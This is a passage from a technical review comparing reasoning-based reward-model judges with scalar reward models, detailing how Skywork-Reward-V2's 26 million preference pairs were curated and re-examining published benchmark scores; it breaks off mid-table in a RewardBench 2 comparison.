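Reasoning judges can also rely on surface features. Chen and colleagues show the written reasoning of two judges comparing answers to a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The judge trained without distillation wrote a rubric about relevance, coverage and clarity, and chose the longer list of symptoms. The full RM-R1 judge, which had been trained to imitate Claude and o3, used better criteria. It put accuracy first and chose the other answer, which matched the label. Its analysis was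 still questionable, because it counted "vision loss" as an error although damage to the retina is a known complication of the disease. The reward did not penalize this because it depended on the verdict, which was right.

The premise about checking has better support. On RM-Bench, the best RM-R1 judge has its largest leads over INF-ORM in mathematics and code, where a judge can solve the problem and compare results. It leads by 26 points in mathematics and 17 in code, but by 8 in chat and less than 1 in safety.

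A scalar model passes its input through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent calculations it can do in sequence. A judge can write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue. Chen and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that this lets the same kind of network solve problems it otherwise could not. But the answer under review often contains its own working. A scalar model could compare many of those written steps at once, which takes a shorter chain of calculation than solving the problem from scratch. The case for intermediate steps is therefore strongest for answers that give a result without showing how they reached it.

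Experiments with longer analyses give mixed results. RM-R1 became more accurate as the limit on its analyses rose from 512 to 8,192 tokens, and RRM also improved when its reasoning could run longer. But when Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on 300 RewardBench items, it did worse than a smaller model they had fine-tuned to write principles and critiques. They concluded that the long reasoning used for mathematics does not greatly improve a general-purpose reward model.

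### Scalar baselines on the judges' own data

The most direct test of the argument is to train a scalar model with the same data and backbone as a judge. Of the five papers, only the one by Liu and colleagues includes this test in its main results. They trained three models to compare with DeepSeek-GRM, using the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma backbone and all the training data each type of model could use. DeepSeek-BTRM is an ordinary scalar model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. DeepSeek-PairRM also outputs numbers, but it compares two answers at once. CLoud writes a critique and then outputs a number.

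| Model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-BTRM (scalar) | 81.7% | 68.3% | 66.7% | 57.9% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek-PairRM (pairwise numbers) | 87.1% | 65.8% | 64.8% | 58.2% | 69.0% |
| CLoud (critique, then number) | 82.0% | 67.1% | 62.4% | 63.4% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one run | 86.0% | 64.7% | 59.8% | 69.0% | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 runs with filter | 90.4% | 67.2% | 63.2% | 70.3% | 72.8% |

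With one run each, the judge beats the ordinary scalar model by only 1.3 points on average. On PPE Correctness it scores 6.9 points lower than the scalar model, and it is still 3.5 points behind with 32 runs and the filter. The argument implies the opposite result, since the answers in PPE Correctness are either right or wrong. The kind of reasoning may matter. DeepSeek-GRM writes criteria and critiques but isn't told to solve the problem first, and its backbone had no prior training in long reasoning. J1, which often drafts a reference answer, raised its 70-billion-parameter backbone's score on the same benchmark from 65.7% to 72.9%.

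DeepSeek-GRM's largest gain, 11.1 points, is on RMB. GPT-4 labelled that benchmark by writing criteria first, much as DeepSeek-GRM does, and some of the gain may come from this similarity. Some may also come from training data, because DeepSeek-GRM trained on general instruction data that a scalar model cannot use. Without this data, an intermediate version of the judge fell from 68.8% to 63.3% on average, below the scalar model.

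Chen and colleagues ran a related test, though their baseline outputs a text verdict instead of a scalar score. They trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen backbone on RM-R1's full data to name the winner immediately. This baseline scored 90.9% on RewardBench, 75.4% on RM-Bench and 65.9% on RMB. The reasoning version scored 91.4%, 79.1% and 73.0%, so its largest gain was again on RMB.

The judge had already made most of that gain after it was trained to imitate the 8,700 analyses from Claude and o3, when it scored 72.0% on RMB. When the team then trained this model to answer without reasoning, its score fell to 65.4%, so the gain depended on both the imitated analyses and letting the judge write its own. DirectJudge, the equivalent baseline for RRM, also trailed its reasoning counterpart on PandaLM, a test of human preferences, by 2.1 points at 32 billion parameters and 2.6 at 7 billion.

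### BR-RM against INF-ORM

BR-RM has the highest average score of the judges that Jiao and colleagues compared. They also removed parts of its design and training data one at a time, and the results give some idea of why it scores higher than INF-ORM.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B | 95.1% | 70.9% | 70.5% | 78.8% |
| BR-RM, 14B | 92.1% | 85.9% | 74.7% | 84.2% |
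| BR-RM in a single turn | 91.3% | 85.2% | 73.3% | 83.3% |
| BR-RM without the Skywork pairs | 91.3% | 85.1% | 69.7% | 82.0% |
| BR-RM without HelpSteer3 | 91.5% | 84.4% | 70.3% | 82.1% |

BR-RM trails INF-ORM by 3.0 points on RewardBench but leads by 15.0 on RM-Bench and 4.2 on RMB, with a backbone one fifth the size. If either the Skywork pairs or HelpSteer3 is removed from its training data, BR-RM falls slightly below INF-ORM on RMB. Removing either dataset also lowers BR-RM's average score more than replacing the two-turn design it is named for with a single turn.

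No single dataset accounts for much of BR-RM's lead over INF-ORM on RM-Bench. BR-RM is 27 points ahead in mathematics and 23 in code, but 1 point behind in safety. Checking responses in writing would produce this pattern, and so would a backbone that is better at mathematics and code. BR-RM's backbone, Qwen3, is newer than INF-ORM's Llama 3.1, and Qwen3's developers had already trained it to reason. The two models also differ in training objective and in much of their data. Jiao and colleagues tested changes to the analysis but did not train a scalar model on BR-RM's preference pairs and backbone, so their results cannot separate these possible causes.

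The judge's accuracy also requires much more computation. On two H100 graphics processors, the 14-billion-parameter BR-RM took 15.9 seconds per comparison, about 64 times as long as INF-ORM's 0.25 seconds. Jiao and colleagues reply that training pipelines can score answers in the background while other work continues. This shortens the wait but does not reduce the computation.

Their comparison also leaves out the strongest scalar models of the time, Skywork-Reward-V2, which had appeared in July 2025, three months before BR-RM. Jiao and colleagues cite the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper and took some of their baseline scores from published work that includes it, but they report no results for its models. They modelled their list of baselines on the one in RM-R1, which dates from May, so INF-ORM remained the strongest scalar model in their comparison. The papers on the other four judges first appeared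 before Skywork-Reward-V2 and could not have included it.

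## How Skywork-Reward-V2's 26 million preference pairs were curated

The Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which BR-RM's comparison left out, are scalar models trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI focused on the training data. They gathered 40 million public preference pairs, called SynPref-40M, and kept 26 million after two stages of curation.

In Stage 1, people and language models labelled fewer than a million pairs over eight rounds. In Stage 2, reward models trained on those labels sorted the other 39 million or so. Language models settled some of the disputed cases, and people took no part in this stage.

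### The raw material

The pairs come from more than 40 sources, mostly datasets on Hugging Face. In over 99% of the pairs, a language model wrote the prompt, the answers or both. More than 95% are in English. According to the Stage 1 labels, about 40% of the prompts ask for information, 33% concern code, 11% ask for advice and 7.5% are mathematics.

Liu and colleagues first tried to keep only the prompts and generate new answers, but this cost too much at the scale they wanted. They also wanted a method that worked on data of mixed and unknown quality, because most public preference data is like that.

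Before each round, Skywork-Reward-V2 removed duplicate pairs and any pair whose prompt overlapped with a benchmark prompt. Two pairs count as duplicates only if the conversation, the chosen answer and the rejected answer all match, so if two datasets contain the same two answers to the same conversation with opposite labels, both copies stay in the pool. Stage 2 can resolve the conflict later, because a reward model can agree with only one of them.

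Curation began with a seed set, version 0.2 of the Skywork pairs, which INF had also used. Stage 1 then drew on a popular mixture of 700,000 pairs that Skywork's own selection had outperformed in 2024. The seed set includes Magpie pairs in which a stray formatting marker reveals which answer was rejected. Checking labels does not solve this problem, because the labels may well be correct. Removing duplicates, empty answers and benchmark overlaps would not solve it either.

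### Five attributes for each pair

Language models describe each Stage 1 pair with five attributes before anyone judges it. Suppose a user asks which planet has the shortest day. One answer says Jupiter, whose day lasts just under ten hours. The other is longer and neatly formatted, and says Mercury because it is closest to the Sun. Also suppose that the source dataset wrongly labels the Mercury answer as chosen.

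| Attribute | What it records | Value for the planet question |
|---|---|---|
| Task category | The kind of request | Information seeking |
| Objectivity | Whether the better answer is a matter of fact or taste | Objective |
| Controversiality | How much people are likely to disagree | Low |
| Desired attributes | The qualities the user wants in an answer | Correct planet, length of its day, brevity |
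| Annotation guideline | How to judge this particular pair | Look up the rotation periods and reject a wrong planet, however well presented |

The guideline resembles the rubric that RM-R1 writes before it judges a chat answer. Only the annotators use the guideline, and the finished reward model is never given it.

People reviewed a random sample of 500 items to check the attributes. They agreed with the task category 96.2% of the time, with controversiality 90.6% and with objectivity 87.4%. They rated the desired attributes 4.5 out of 5 on average and the guidelines 4.0. The errors in objectivity, about one in eight, matter because the team used that attribute to decide which pairs people should label first.

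### Stage 1: gold and silver labels

A gold label comes from a person and a silver label from a group of language models. In Stage 1, the team trains reward models on the silver pairs and tests them on the gold pairs.

The human annotators see the conversation, both answers and the attributes. They may use search engines, chatbots and specialised models for mathematics or code, but they may not leave the decision entirely to a model. For objective pairs, a language model has often marked each answer correct or incorrect in advance. The annotator still reads the answers but does not have to question a chatbot about each one.

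Annotators start with objective pairs on which people are unlikely to disagree. They discard a pair if they can't tell which answer is better, for instance when the question is vague and both answers ask for clarification in slightly different words. The gold set therefore leans towards clear-cut cases and contains less information about taste. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators follow the guideline for each pair instead of stating their own preference, which makes labels more consistent but may leave out minority views.

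Once the seed set has its first labels, each round has three steps:

1. **Train.** The team trains a scalar model on the silver pairs collected so far and keeps the version that is most accurate on the gold pairs. For every gold pair, they record p, the probability the model gives to the answer that people preferred.
2. **Search.** A program looks through the unverified pool for pairs that resemble the gold pairs the model got wrong or was unsure about.
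3. **Label.** Language models label the pairs that the search found, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. These pairs join the silver set. Any pairs that people label join the gold set.

The search compares embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. Each embedding covers the conversation and the attributes but not the two answers, so the search finds similar requests that should be judged by similar standards, regardless of their answers.

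The number of pairs to retrieve for each gold pair, k, depends on p:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = ⌈8 · (1 − p)⌉ if p > 0.5

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

| p | Model's ranking of the gold pair | Calculation | Pairs retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Wrong | Maximum | 8 |
| 0.55 | Right, but barely | 8 × 0.45 = 3.6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | Right, with confidence | 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 | 1 |

The number of pairs retrieved drops from eight at p = 0.5 to four just above it. It never falls to zero, because the logistic function never quite reaches 1. If 100 gold pairs consist of 25 with p = 0.3, 25 with p = 0.55 and 50 with p = 0.9, the search returns up to 350 pairs, 200 of them from the 25 that the model got wrong.

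Suppose that in one round the model misranks a gold pair about the largest moon in the solar system, with p = 0.3. The search returns eight similar pairs, including the planet question. Each language model receives the human annotators' instructions, minus the passages on tools it lacks, and up to eight human-labelled pairs with their attributes. It then receives the Jupiter and Mercury answers in random order, labelled "Candidate 1" and "Candidate 2". Each model judges the pair several times. The program combines each model's verdicts into one, then combines the results across models to reduce the influence of any single model's bias.

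Most of the models pick Jupiter. That contradicts the source dataset's label, so the pair goes to a discard pile. If the source had labelled Jupiter as chosen, the pair would have joined the silver set, and the next round's reward model would have trained on it.

The team also tested each round's model on a separate set of human-labelled pairs. They used the result only as a sanity check, not to decide whether to go ahead with the next round.

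### Stage 2: sorting without people

Asking several large language models about each of the remaining 39 million pairs would have been too expensive, so two reward models did most of the checking. One was the best model from Stage 1, which was trained on silver labels. The other, which Liu and colleagues call the gold reward model, was trained only on the pairs that people had verified.

The original label must pass two tests. The gold reward model has to agree with it, and so does either the best model or the group of language models. The language models are needed only when the best model gives the labelled winner a probability of 0.5 or less. Taken together, these rules lead to five cases:

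| Best Stage 1 model | Language models | Gold reward model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the label | Not asked | Agrees | Keep |
| Agrees with the label | Not asked | Disagrees | Discard |
| Disagrees | Agree with the label | Agrees | Keep |
| Disagrees | Agree with the label | Disagrees | Discard |
| Disagrees | Disagree | Either | Discard |

The language models' prompts again include similar gold pairs as examples. If the retrieval rule uses the disputed pair's own p, each prompt includes the maximum of eight examples, because only pairs with p of 0.5 or less reach the language models.

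Suppose the Stage 1 search missed the planet question. In Stage 2, the best model scores the Jupiter answer 2.0 and the Mercury answer 0.5. The source labelled Mercury as chosen, so p = σ(0.5 − 2.0), or 0.18. Because the model disagrees with the label, the pair goes to the language models. They also pick Jupiter, so the pair is discarded regardless of the gold reward model's scores. With the opposite label, p would have been 0.82, and the pair would have skipped the language models and been kept if the gold reward model also preferred Jupiter.

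About 5 million pairs passed the consistency check without needing attributes or new labels. Stage 1 contributed less than a million, which leaves at least 20 million of the 26 million. Liu and colleagues do not break down the remaining pairs, so it is hard to tell how many of the final labels a language model reviewed during curation.

They checked the decisions against human judgement on a random sample. People agreed with the label on 86% of the pairs the two reward models kept, and with the reversed label on 92% of the pairs the models rejected. With the gold reward model alone, the rates were 84% and 88%. If the two-model rates hold for all 26 million kept pairs and 14 million discarded ones, the original labels matched human judgement on only about 59% of the 40 million, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

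By the same estimate, people would dispute about 3.6 million of the labels remaining in the curated set. Some of these disputes will reflect differences in taste rather than labeling errors.

The filter also favours data that a scalar model can fit. People's preferences can form a circle, where they prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this, so the gold reward model's scores must contradict at least one of the three labels, which the filter then removes. A pairwise judge could in principle learn all three. Liu and colleagues regard such circles mostly as noise from near ties and mixed groups of annotators. They used the Bradley-Terry model because most other open reward models do, and they note that the same curated data could also train models that allow for circles.

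The finished models start from ordinary chat models, not from the two filtering models, so much of what they learn from the Stage 2 pairs is what the filtering models had already learned. This is close to distillation, although the labels come from the source datasets and the filter only selects among them.

### Flipping the discarded pairs

If a preference pair is mislabeled and its two answers are not equally good, the reverse label is correct. Liu and colleagues therefore tried returning discarded pairs to the training data with the chosen and rejected answers swapped, which requires no extra labeling. In the planet example, Jupiter would become the chosen answer.

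Flipping a pair can add more useful data than discarding it, but it is riskier because a pair flipped by mistake becomes a new wrong label. If the sample's 92% rate held for all 14 million pairs, flipping them would add about 12.9 million labels that people agree with and 1.1 million that they do not. For near ties, flipping replaces one arbitrary label with another.

The experimental model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M uses these flipped pairs. On the project page, Liu and colleagues describe its training data as all 40 million pairs with about a third of the labels flipped, which fits 14 million out of 40 million. The paper describes the added pairs more narrowly, as flipped pairs that agree with humans. People cannot have checked 14 million pairs one by one, so "agree with humans" presumably means that they agree with the gold reward model.

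The 40M model outscores the regular 8-billion-parameter model on all seven benchmarks, but the project page recommends it only for research and other non-production uses. According to the paper, the benefit of flipping is purely an empirical finding, and the team lacked the resources to examine the flipped pairs thoroughly.

### People, time and money

Fewer than 20 trained annotators worked on the project, which took about nine months. Some of the paper's authors also labelled pairs, without extra pay, to speed up the work. Each label took ten seconds to five minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week.

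At that pace, people would produce 78,000 to 117,000 labels over 39 weeks, at a total cost of about $8,000 to $82,000. Elsewhere, the paper gives the number of fully human-verified pairs as "fewer than 500K", which is consistent with this lower estimate but may suggest a much larger human effort. If the number is around 100,000, people labelled about one pair for every 260 in the curated set.

Liu and colleagues also give a formula for planning the cost of a similar project:

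total cost ≈ c_H · (gold pairs) + c_L1 · (silver pairs) + c_L2 · (Stage 2 pairs)

Their worked example assumes that a gold label costs $0.50 (c_H), a silver label $0.05 (c_L1), and a Stage 2 pair $0.01 (c_L2). These are planning assumptions, not the project's actual costs, but they allow a rough estimate for SynPref-40M. At these prices, 100,000 gold labels would cost $50,000, 900,000 silver labels $45,000, and 39 million Stage 2 pairs $390,000. The automatic Stage 2 would account for about 80% of the total, despite having the lowest cost per pair.

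The worked example contains a budgeting error. It describes how a developer with $50,000 could train an 8-billion-parameter model to match INF-ORM by spending $25,000 on 50,000 gold labels and the other $25,000 on 500,000 silver labels and several million Stage 2 pairs. At the stated prices, the silver labels alone would use up the second $25,000, leaving nothing for the Stage 2 pairs.

### The eight models

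Seven of the eight Skywork-Reward-V2 models trained on the 26 million curated pairs, and the eighth is the 40M version. Four use Qwen3 backbones with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Two use Llama 3.2 backbones with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and the last two, including the 40M version, use the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Liu and colleagues expected a 70-billion-parameter backbone to score higher, but decided against one because of the cost of training on so many pairs and because smaller models are easier to use in RLHF.

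The Skywork team trained the models on 64 Nvidia H800 graphics processors and allowed up to 16,384 tokens per conversation. In early experiments, they updated the models' weights after every 256 pairs. For the final runs, they raised this to 10,240 pairs, which cut the number of updates in one pass over the data from about 100,000 to about 2,500. The change reduced training compute by around 35% and did not affect the final accuracy.

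The project page demonstrates the main 8-billion-parameter model on a word problem much like the one on INF-ORM's model card. Jane has 12 apples, gives away four, buys one, and shares the rest equally with her two siblings. The model scores the correct answer, three apples each, at 23.0 and scores a wrong answer, which divides the apples between only the two siblings, at 3.6.

The gap of 19.4 is far wider than INF-ORM's gap of 2.08 on a different problem. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, INF-ORM's scores imply an 11% chance that the wrong answer was the better one, while the Skywork model's scores imply about four chances in a billion for Jane's wrong answer. The comparison is not quite fair, because Jane's wrong answer also contradicts itself by calculating 4.5 apples each and then concluding that everyone gets four. The wide gap is also little evidence of how the model would do on a harder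 question.

### What Skywork has released

Anyone can download the eight models. The Qwen3 versions use the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, and the Llama versions use Meta's own licence. Skywork has also published the seed set of about 77,000 pairs, but with its 2024 labels rather than those that annotators verified for this project.

SynPref-40M does not appear to be public. The paper announces the release of the models but describes the dataset only as collected and curated by the team. As of April 2026, the project page linked to the models but not to the data. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, no longer names the dataset and announces no release. Licences should not be the obstacle, since Liu and colleagues write that their sources' terms permit redistribution and that they keep licence and attribution files for the dataset.

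Without the data, other researchers cannot inspect the kept and flipped labels or train a reasoning judge on the same 26 million pairs to compare it with Skywork-Reward-V2.

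## Skywork-Reward-V2 against reasoning judges, benchmark by benchmark

Without the training data, outsiders can compare Skywork-Reward-V2 with the reasoning judges only by benchmark scores, most of which come from Liu and colleagues. The scalar models lead by wide margins, but more than half of the widest margin comes from differences in scoring, and every margin is smaller when the scalar model uses a Qwen3 backbone instead of a Llama one.

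### The published scores

The comparison includes EvalPlanner, a judge from Meta that predates J1. Saha, Li and colleagues trained it to write a plan for evaluating answers to the prompt, apply the plan to two answers, and name the better one (*Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). Its training examples were pairs of its own analyses, one ending in the right verdict and one in the wrong one.

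| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench | RMB | PPE Preference | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4% | 92.8% | 83.4% | 80.0% | 86.4% | 77.3% | 84.1% |
| The same with flipped pairs (40M) | 97.8% | 96.0% | 87.2% | 83.4% | 89.3% | 79.8% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B | 93.7% | 82.6% | 75.1% | 73.4% | 81.2% | 70.6% | 78.2% |
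| INF-ORM, 70B | 95.1% | 75.4% | 64.4% | 70.2% | 70.5% | 64.2% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B, with filter | 90.4% | – | 63.2% | – | 70.3% | 67.2% | – |
| RM-R1, Qwen2.5, 32B | 92.9% | 79.1% | – | – | 73.0% | – | – |
| RM-R1, R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | 90.9% | 83.9% | – | – | 69.8% | – | – |
| EvalPlanner, Llama 3.3, 70B | 93.8% | 82.1% | – | 56.6% | – | – | – |
| J1, 70B | 93.3% | 82.7% | 72.9% | 60.0% | – | 66.3% | – |

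The Llama-3.1-8B model beats every judge in the table on every benchmark where both have a score. Its lead over the best of them is under three points on RewardBench, about nine on RM-Bench, ten on each half of PPE, 13 on RMB and 20 on JudgeBench.

Some of the much smaller Skywork models also do well. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores 68.3% on PPE Correctness, against 59.2% for the 8-billion-parameter J1 and 63.2% for DeepSeek-GRM. Whitehouse and colleagues prompted DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, to act as a judge. It scored 76.5% on PPE Correctness and 88.6% on RM-Bench, ahead of every trained judge in the table but behind the Llama-3.1-8B Skywork model, which scored 83.4% and 92.8%.

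In the comparison table, 17 of the judges' 35 cells are empty. Liu and colleagues say this is because the models were unreleased. No judge has a RewardBench 2 score, only J1 and EvalPlanner have JudgeBench scores, and RRM is not in the table. Most of the filled cells repeat figures from the judges' own papers, but the table lists the Qwen2.5 version of RM-R1 at 92.9% on RewardBench, while the RM-R1 paper reported 91.4%.

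On PPE Preference, training data that resembles the test can matter more than the kind of model. Liu and colleagues also trained a scalar model only on a public set of about 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes, the same kind of votes the benchmark uses. It scored 69.4% there, above every judge in the table, but averaged only 61.7% over the seven benchmarks.

### Answer order and the JudgeBench gap

The 20-point gap between J1 and the Llama-3.1-8B model on JudgeBench combines figures from different scoring rules.

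Liu and colleagues' 80.0% for the Llama-3.1-8B model is the plain mean of four subject scores, so the 42 coding pairs count as much in total as the 154 knowledge pairs. Saha and colleagues weight every pair equally, and the J1 paper probably does too. With that weighting, the model gets 275 of 350 pairs right, or 78.6%.

Answer order makes a much larger difference. J1's 60.0% counts only the pairs it judged correctly in both orders, whereas order doesn't affect a scalar model's verdict. Whitehouse and colleagues also report J1's accuracy in each order separately, 68.9% in one and 72.6% in the other. J1's verdict changed on 20.6% of the pairs when the answers were swapped.

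| JudgeBench, every pair counted equally | Right in both orders | Right in one order, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% | 78.6% |
| J1, 70B | 60.0% | 70.8% |
| Gap | 18.6 points | 7.8 points |

The fairer column depends on how a developer uses the judge. A developer who runs it once per pair, in random order, can expect the right answer about 71% of the time. One who runs it in both orders, and chooses at random when the two verdicts contradict each other, can expect about 70%.

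The pointwise version of J1 avoids the order problem but often gives both responses the same score. At 70 billion parameters it also scored 60.0%, with ties on 16.6% of the pairs. Counting half of the ties as correct would raise its score to 68.3%. Scalar models rarely tie because their scores have many decimal places.

EvalPlanner's scores follow the strict rule on RM-Bench as well as JudgeBench. Liu and colleagues and Whitehouse and colleagues both list its 82.1% on RM-Bench beside J1's 82.7%, but J1 had to be right in only one random order. EvalPlanner may well be better than J1 on that benchmark, and Skywork's lead over EvalPlanner is somewhat smaller than it looks.

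On PPE Correctness, the lenient rule favours J1, which scored 72.9% with the responses in one order but only 61.2% when it had to be right in both. The strict rule would therefore widen Skywork's lead from 10.5 points to 22.2. When every benchmark is scored on a single order, the Llama-3.1-8B Skywork model leads the largest J1 by about three points on RewardBench and by eight to eleven on PPE, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. That is still a large lead for a model that has about a ninth of the parameters and writes no analysis.

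### JudgeBench by subject

Liu and colleagues also compare their models with o3-mini, a small general reasoning model from OpenAI, used as a judge. At its "high" setting, which allows the most reasoning, o3-mini has a higher JudgeBench average than the Llama-3.1-8B model. Tan and colleagues give the number of pairs in each subject, which helps readers judge how much each percentage means.

| Subject | Pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | o3-mini (high) | Scalar model's lead in pairs |
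|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 154 | 76.6% | 67.5% | +14 |
| Reasoning | 98 | 75.5% | 89.8% | −14 |
| Mathematics | 56 | 89.3% | 87.5% | +1 |
| Coding | 42 | 78.6% | 100% | −9 |
| Mean of the four subjects | | 80.0% | 86.2% | |
| All pairs counted equally | 350 | 78.6% | 80.9% | −8 |

Liu and colleagues say their model outperforms o3-mini (high) in mathematics, but the difference is a single pair. The overall gap of 6.2 points falls to 2.3 when every pair counts equally. The 40M version gets 286 pairs right, compared with 283 for o3-mini. If o3-mini was scored under the benchmark's official rule, which requires a correct judgment in both orders, its score understates its accuracy in a single order.

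The scores on individual subjects differ far more than the totals. The knowledge questions come from college-level exams, and a judge that lacks the relevant fact can't derive it by writing more. The reasoning problems include logic puzzles, where working through the clues one at a time helps.

The lower settings of o3-mini support this explanation. Moving from "low" to "high" makes the same model reason more without changing its training data. Its accuracy rose by 20 points on reasoning and 17 on coding, but by only four or five on knowledge and mathematics. Reasoning and coding are also the two subjects in which the scalar model trails, so curated preference data had not replaced written reasoning there. At the low setting, o3-mini scored 69.4% on the reasoning problems, below the scalar model's 75.5%, so a short analysis was not enough to match the scalar model. The group of language models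 that labelled Skywork's data also beats the scalar model on JudgeBench.

EvalPlanner writes an analysis but still did badly in these subjects. Under the strict rule, it got 56.1% of the reasoning pairs and 42.9% of the coding pairs right. Before training, its Llama backbone got 45.2% of the coding pairs right with a plain prompt, which is one more pair. Saha and colleagues started from an ordinary chat model and trained it on general requests and mathematics, whereas OpenAI built o3-mini for reasoning.

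### The gap between backbones

Liu and colleagues trained several backbones on the same 26 million pairs, and the results vary widely.

| Backbone | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, Hard only | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 74.4% | 54.8% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 78.7% | 59.7% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 81.6% | 67.9% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.6% | 70.1% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 76.3% | 57.8% | 72.3% |
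| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.1% | 67.8% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.8% | 86.5% | 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.6% | – | 75.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.1% | – | 82.8% |

With a Qwen3-8B backbone, Skywork-Reward-V2 loses its lead over the judges on RM-Bench. It scores 82.6%, level with J1 and EvalPlanner and slightly below RM-R1's 83.9%. It still leads the best judge by eight points on RMB and two on PPE Correctness. On JudgeBench, its lead over J1 falls to about one point if every pair counts equally and J1 is scored on a single ordering of each pair.

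Model family alone doesn't explain the difference. The 3-billion-parameter Llama and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 score within a point of each other on RM-Bench and in their average across benchmarks, but increasing the size to 8 billion parameters adds 11.7 points on RM-Bench for Llama and one point for Qwen3. On the Hard comparisons, which test style bias, Llama gains 18.7 points and Qwen3 gains 2.2.

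The cause of this jump is not established. One possibility is that Llama models wrote many of the answers in public preference data, such as the Magpie pairs, and a Llama backbone may recognise their errors more easily. The 3-billion-parameter Llama's ordinary scores and Gemma 2's strong ones count against this. A second possibility is that Skywork tracked benchmark scores on a preliminary Llama-3.1-8B model during development, so its training settings may suit that backbone best. A third is contamination, meaning that the larger Llama had learned benchmark items.

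The Qwen models may also be unusually weak at this task, since both of those with 7 or 8 billion parameters score below Gemma as well as Llama. Much of Qwen3's training taught it to reason in writing, which may be of little use when a model has to output a score immediately. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

Models with similar averages on RM-Bench can also have opposite strengths. Skywork's Qwen3-8B model scores 91.9% on the Easy comparisons, 85.7% on Normal and 70.1% on Hard, so it is still influenced by an attractive style. EvalPlanner scores 81.1%, 80.8% and 84.3% under the stricter rule. It makes more mistakes on the Easy pairs but shows no sign of being misled by style. Skywork's Llama-3.1-8B model beats EvalPlanner at all three levels, though by only 2.2 points on Hard.

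### Judges on the same Qwen3 backbone

The judge F/S-RM allows a closer comparison because it uses the same Qwen3-8B backbone as one of the Skywork models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, trained it on 20,000 preference pairs to judge in two ways. In fast mode, the model reads both answers and names the winner with its first token. In slow mode, the prompt ends with the extra word "tie", which triggers a written analysis before the verdict.

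| Model on Qwen3-8B | Training pairs | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F/S-RM, fast | 20,000 | 87.5% | 80.3% | 65.1% | 77.6% |
| F/S-RM, slow | 20,000 | 91.9% | 88.2% | 72.4% | 84.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 26 million | 93.7% | 82.6% | 73.4% | 83.2% |

These rows roughly fill three cells of the two-by-two design. The missing cell is a judge trained on the curated pairs. Written reasoning raised the average by 6.6 points over the fast mode, while Skywork's model, with curated data and no reasoning, scored 5.6 points above the fast mode. The two averages are nearly the same on this backbone, but reasoning helped far more on RM-Bench and curation helped slightly more on RewardBench.

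The estimate of reasoning's effect is less confounded than the estimate of curation's effect because the fast and slow modes share one set of weights, although the reinforcement learning stage trained only the slow mode directly. The curation estimate compares models from different teams, and the fast mode is not a true scalar model because it sees both answers at once.

The version of BR-RM with a Qwen3-8B backbone scores 91.0% on RewardBench and 85.0% on RM-Bench. It too trails Skywork's Qwen3 model on RewardBench and leads it on RM-Bench.

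### Best-of-N on RMB

On RMB's best-of-N part, all eight Skywork models beat all the judges in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.3% | 82.8% | 82.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B | 76.5% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 68.4% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% | 68.2% | 66.1% |
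| RM-R1, Qwen2.5, 32B | 63.6% | 68.2% | 65.9% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, with filter | 64.2% | 58.0% | 61.1% |

Best-of-N magnifies differences in accuracy because the best answer has to beat every worse one. The published figures imply that the Llama-3.1-8B model is right on about 90% of RMB's ordinary pairs and RM-R1 on about 80%. If a test requires two correct comparisons and the errors are independent, the expected scores are 81% and 64%, which are close to the actual results and widen the gap from about 10 points to about 17.

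A model with 0.6 billion parameters beats GPT-4o here, which is surprising because GPT-4 produced the benchmark's labels. The ratings behind those labels may follow patterns that a scalar model can learn from large amounts of preference data, much of which language models also labeled.

In the best-of-N test of PPE Correctness, the Skywork models select better answers as the number of candidates increases to 32, except for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on graduate-level science questions.

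### RewardBench 2 and the ties problem

Liu and colleagues' comparison includes no RewardBench 2 scores for judges trained by reinforcement learning. The closest substitutes are prompted chatbots and LMUnit, a generative reward model that checks answers against written criteria. LMUnit led the benchmark just before Skywork-Reward-V2 came out.

| Domain | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-0.6B | INF-ORM, 70B | LMUnit, 72B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
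|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6% | 79.8% | 58.2% | 74.1% | 87.2% | 65.7% |
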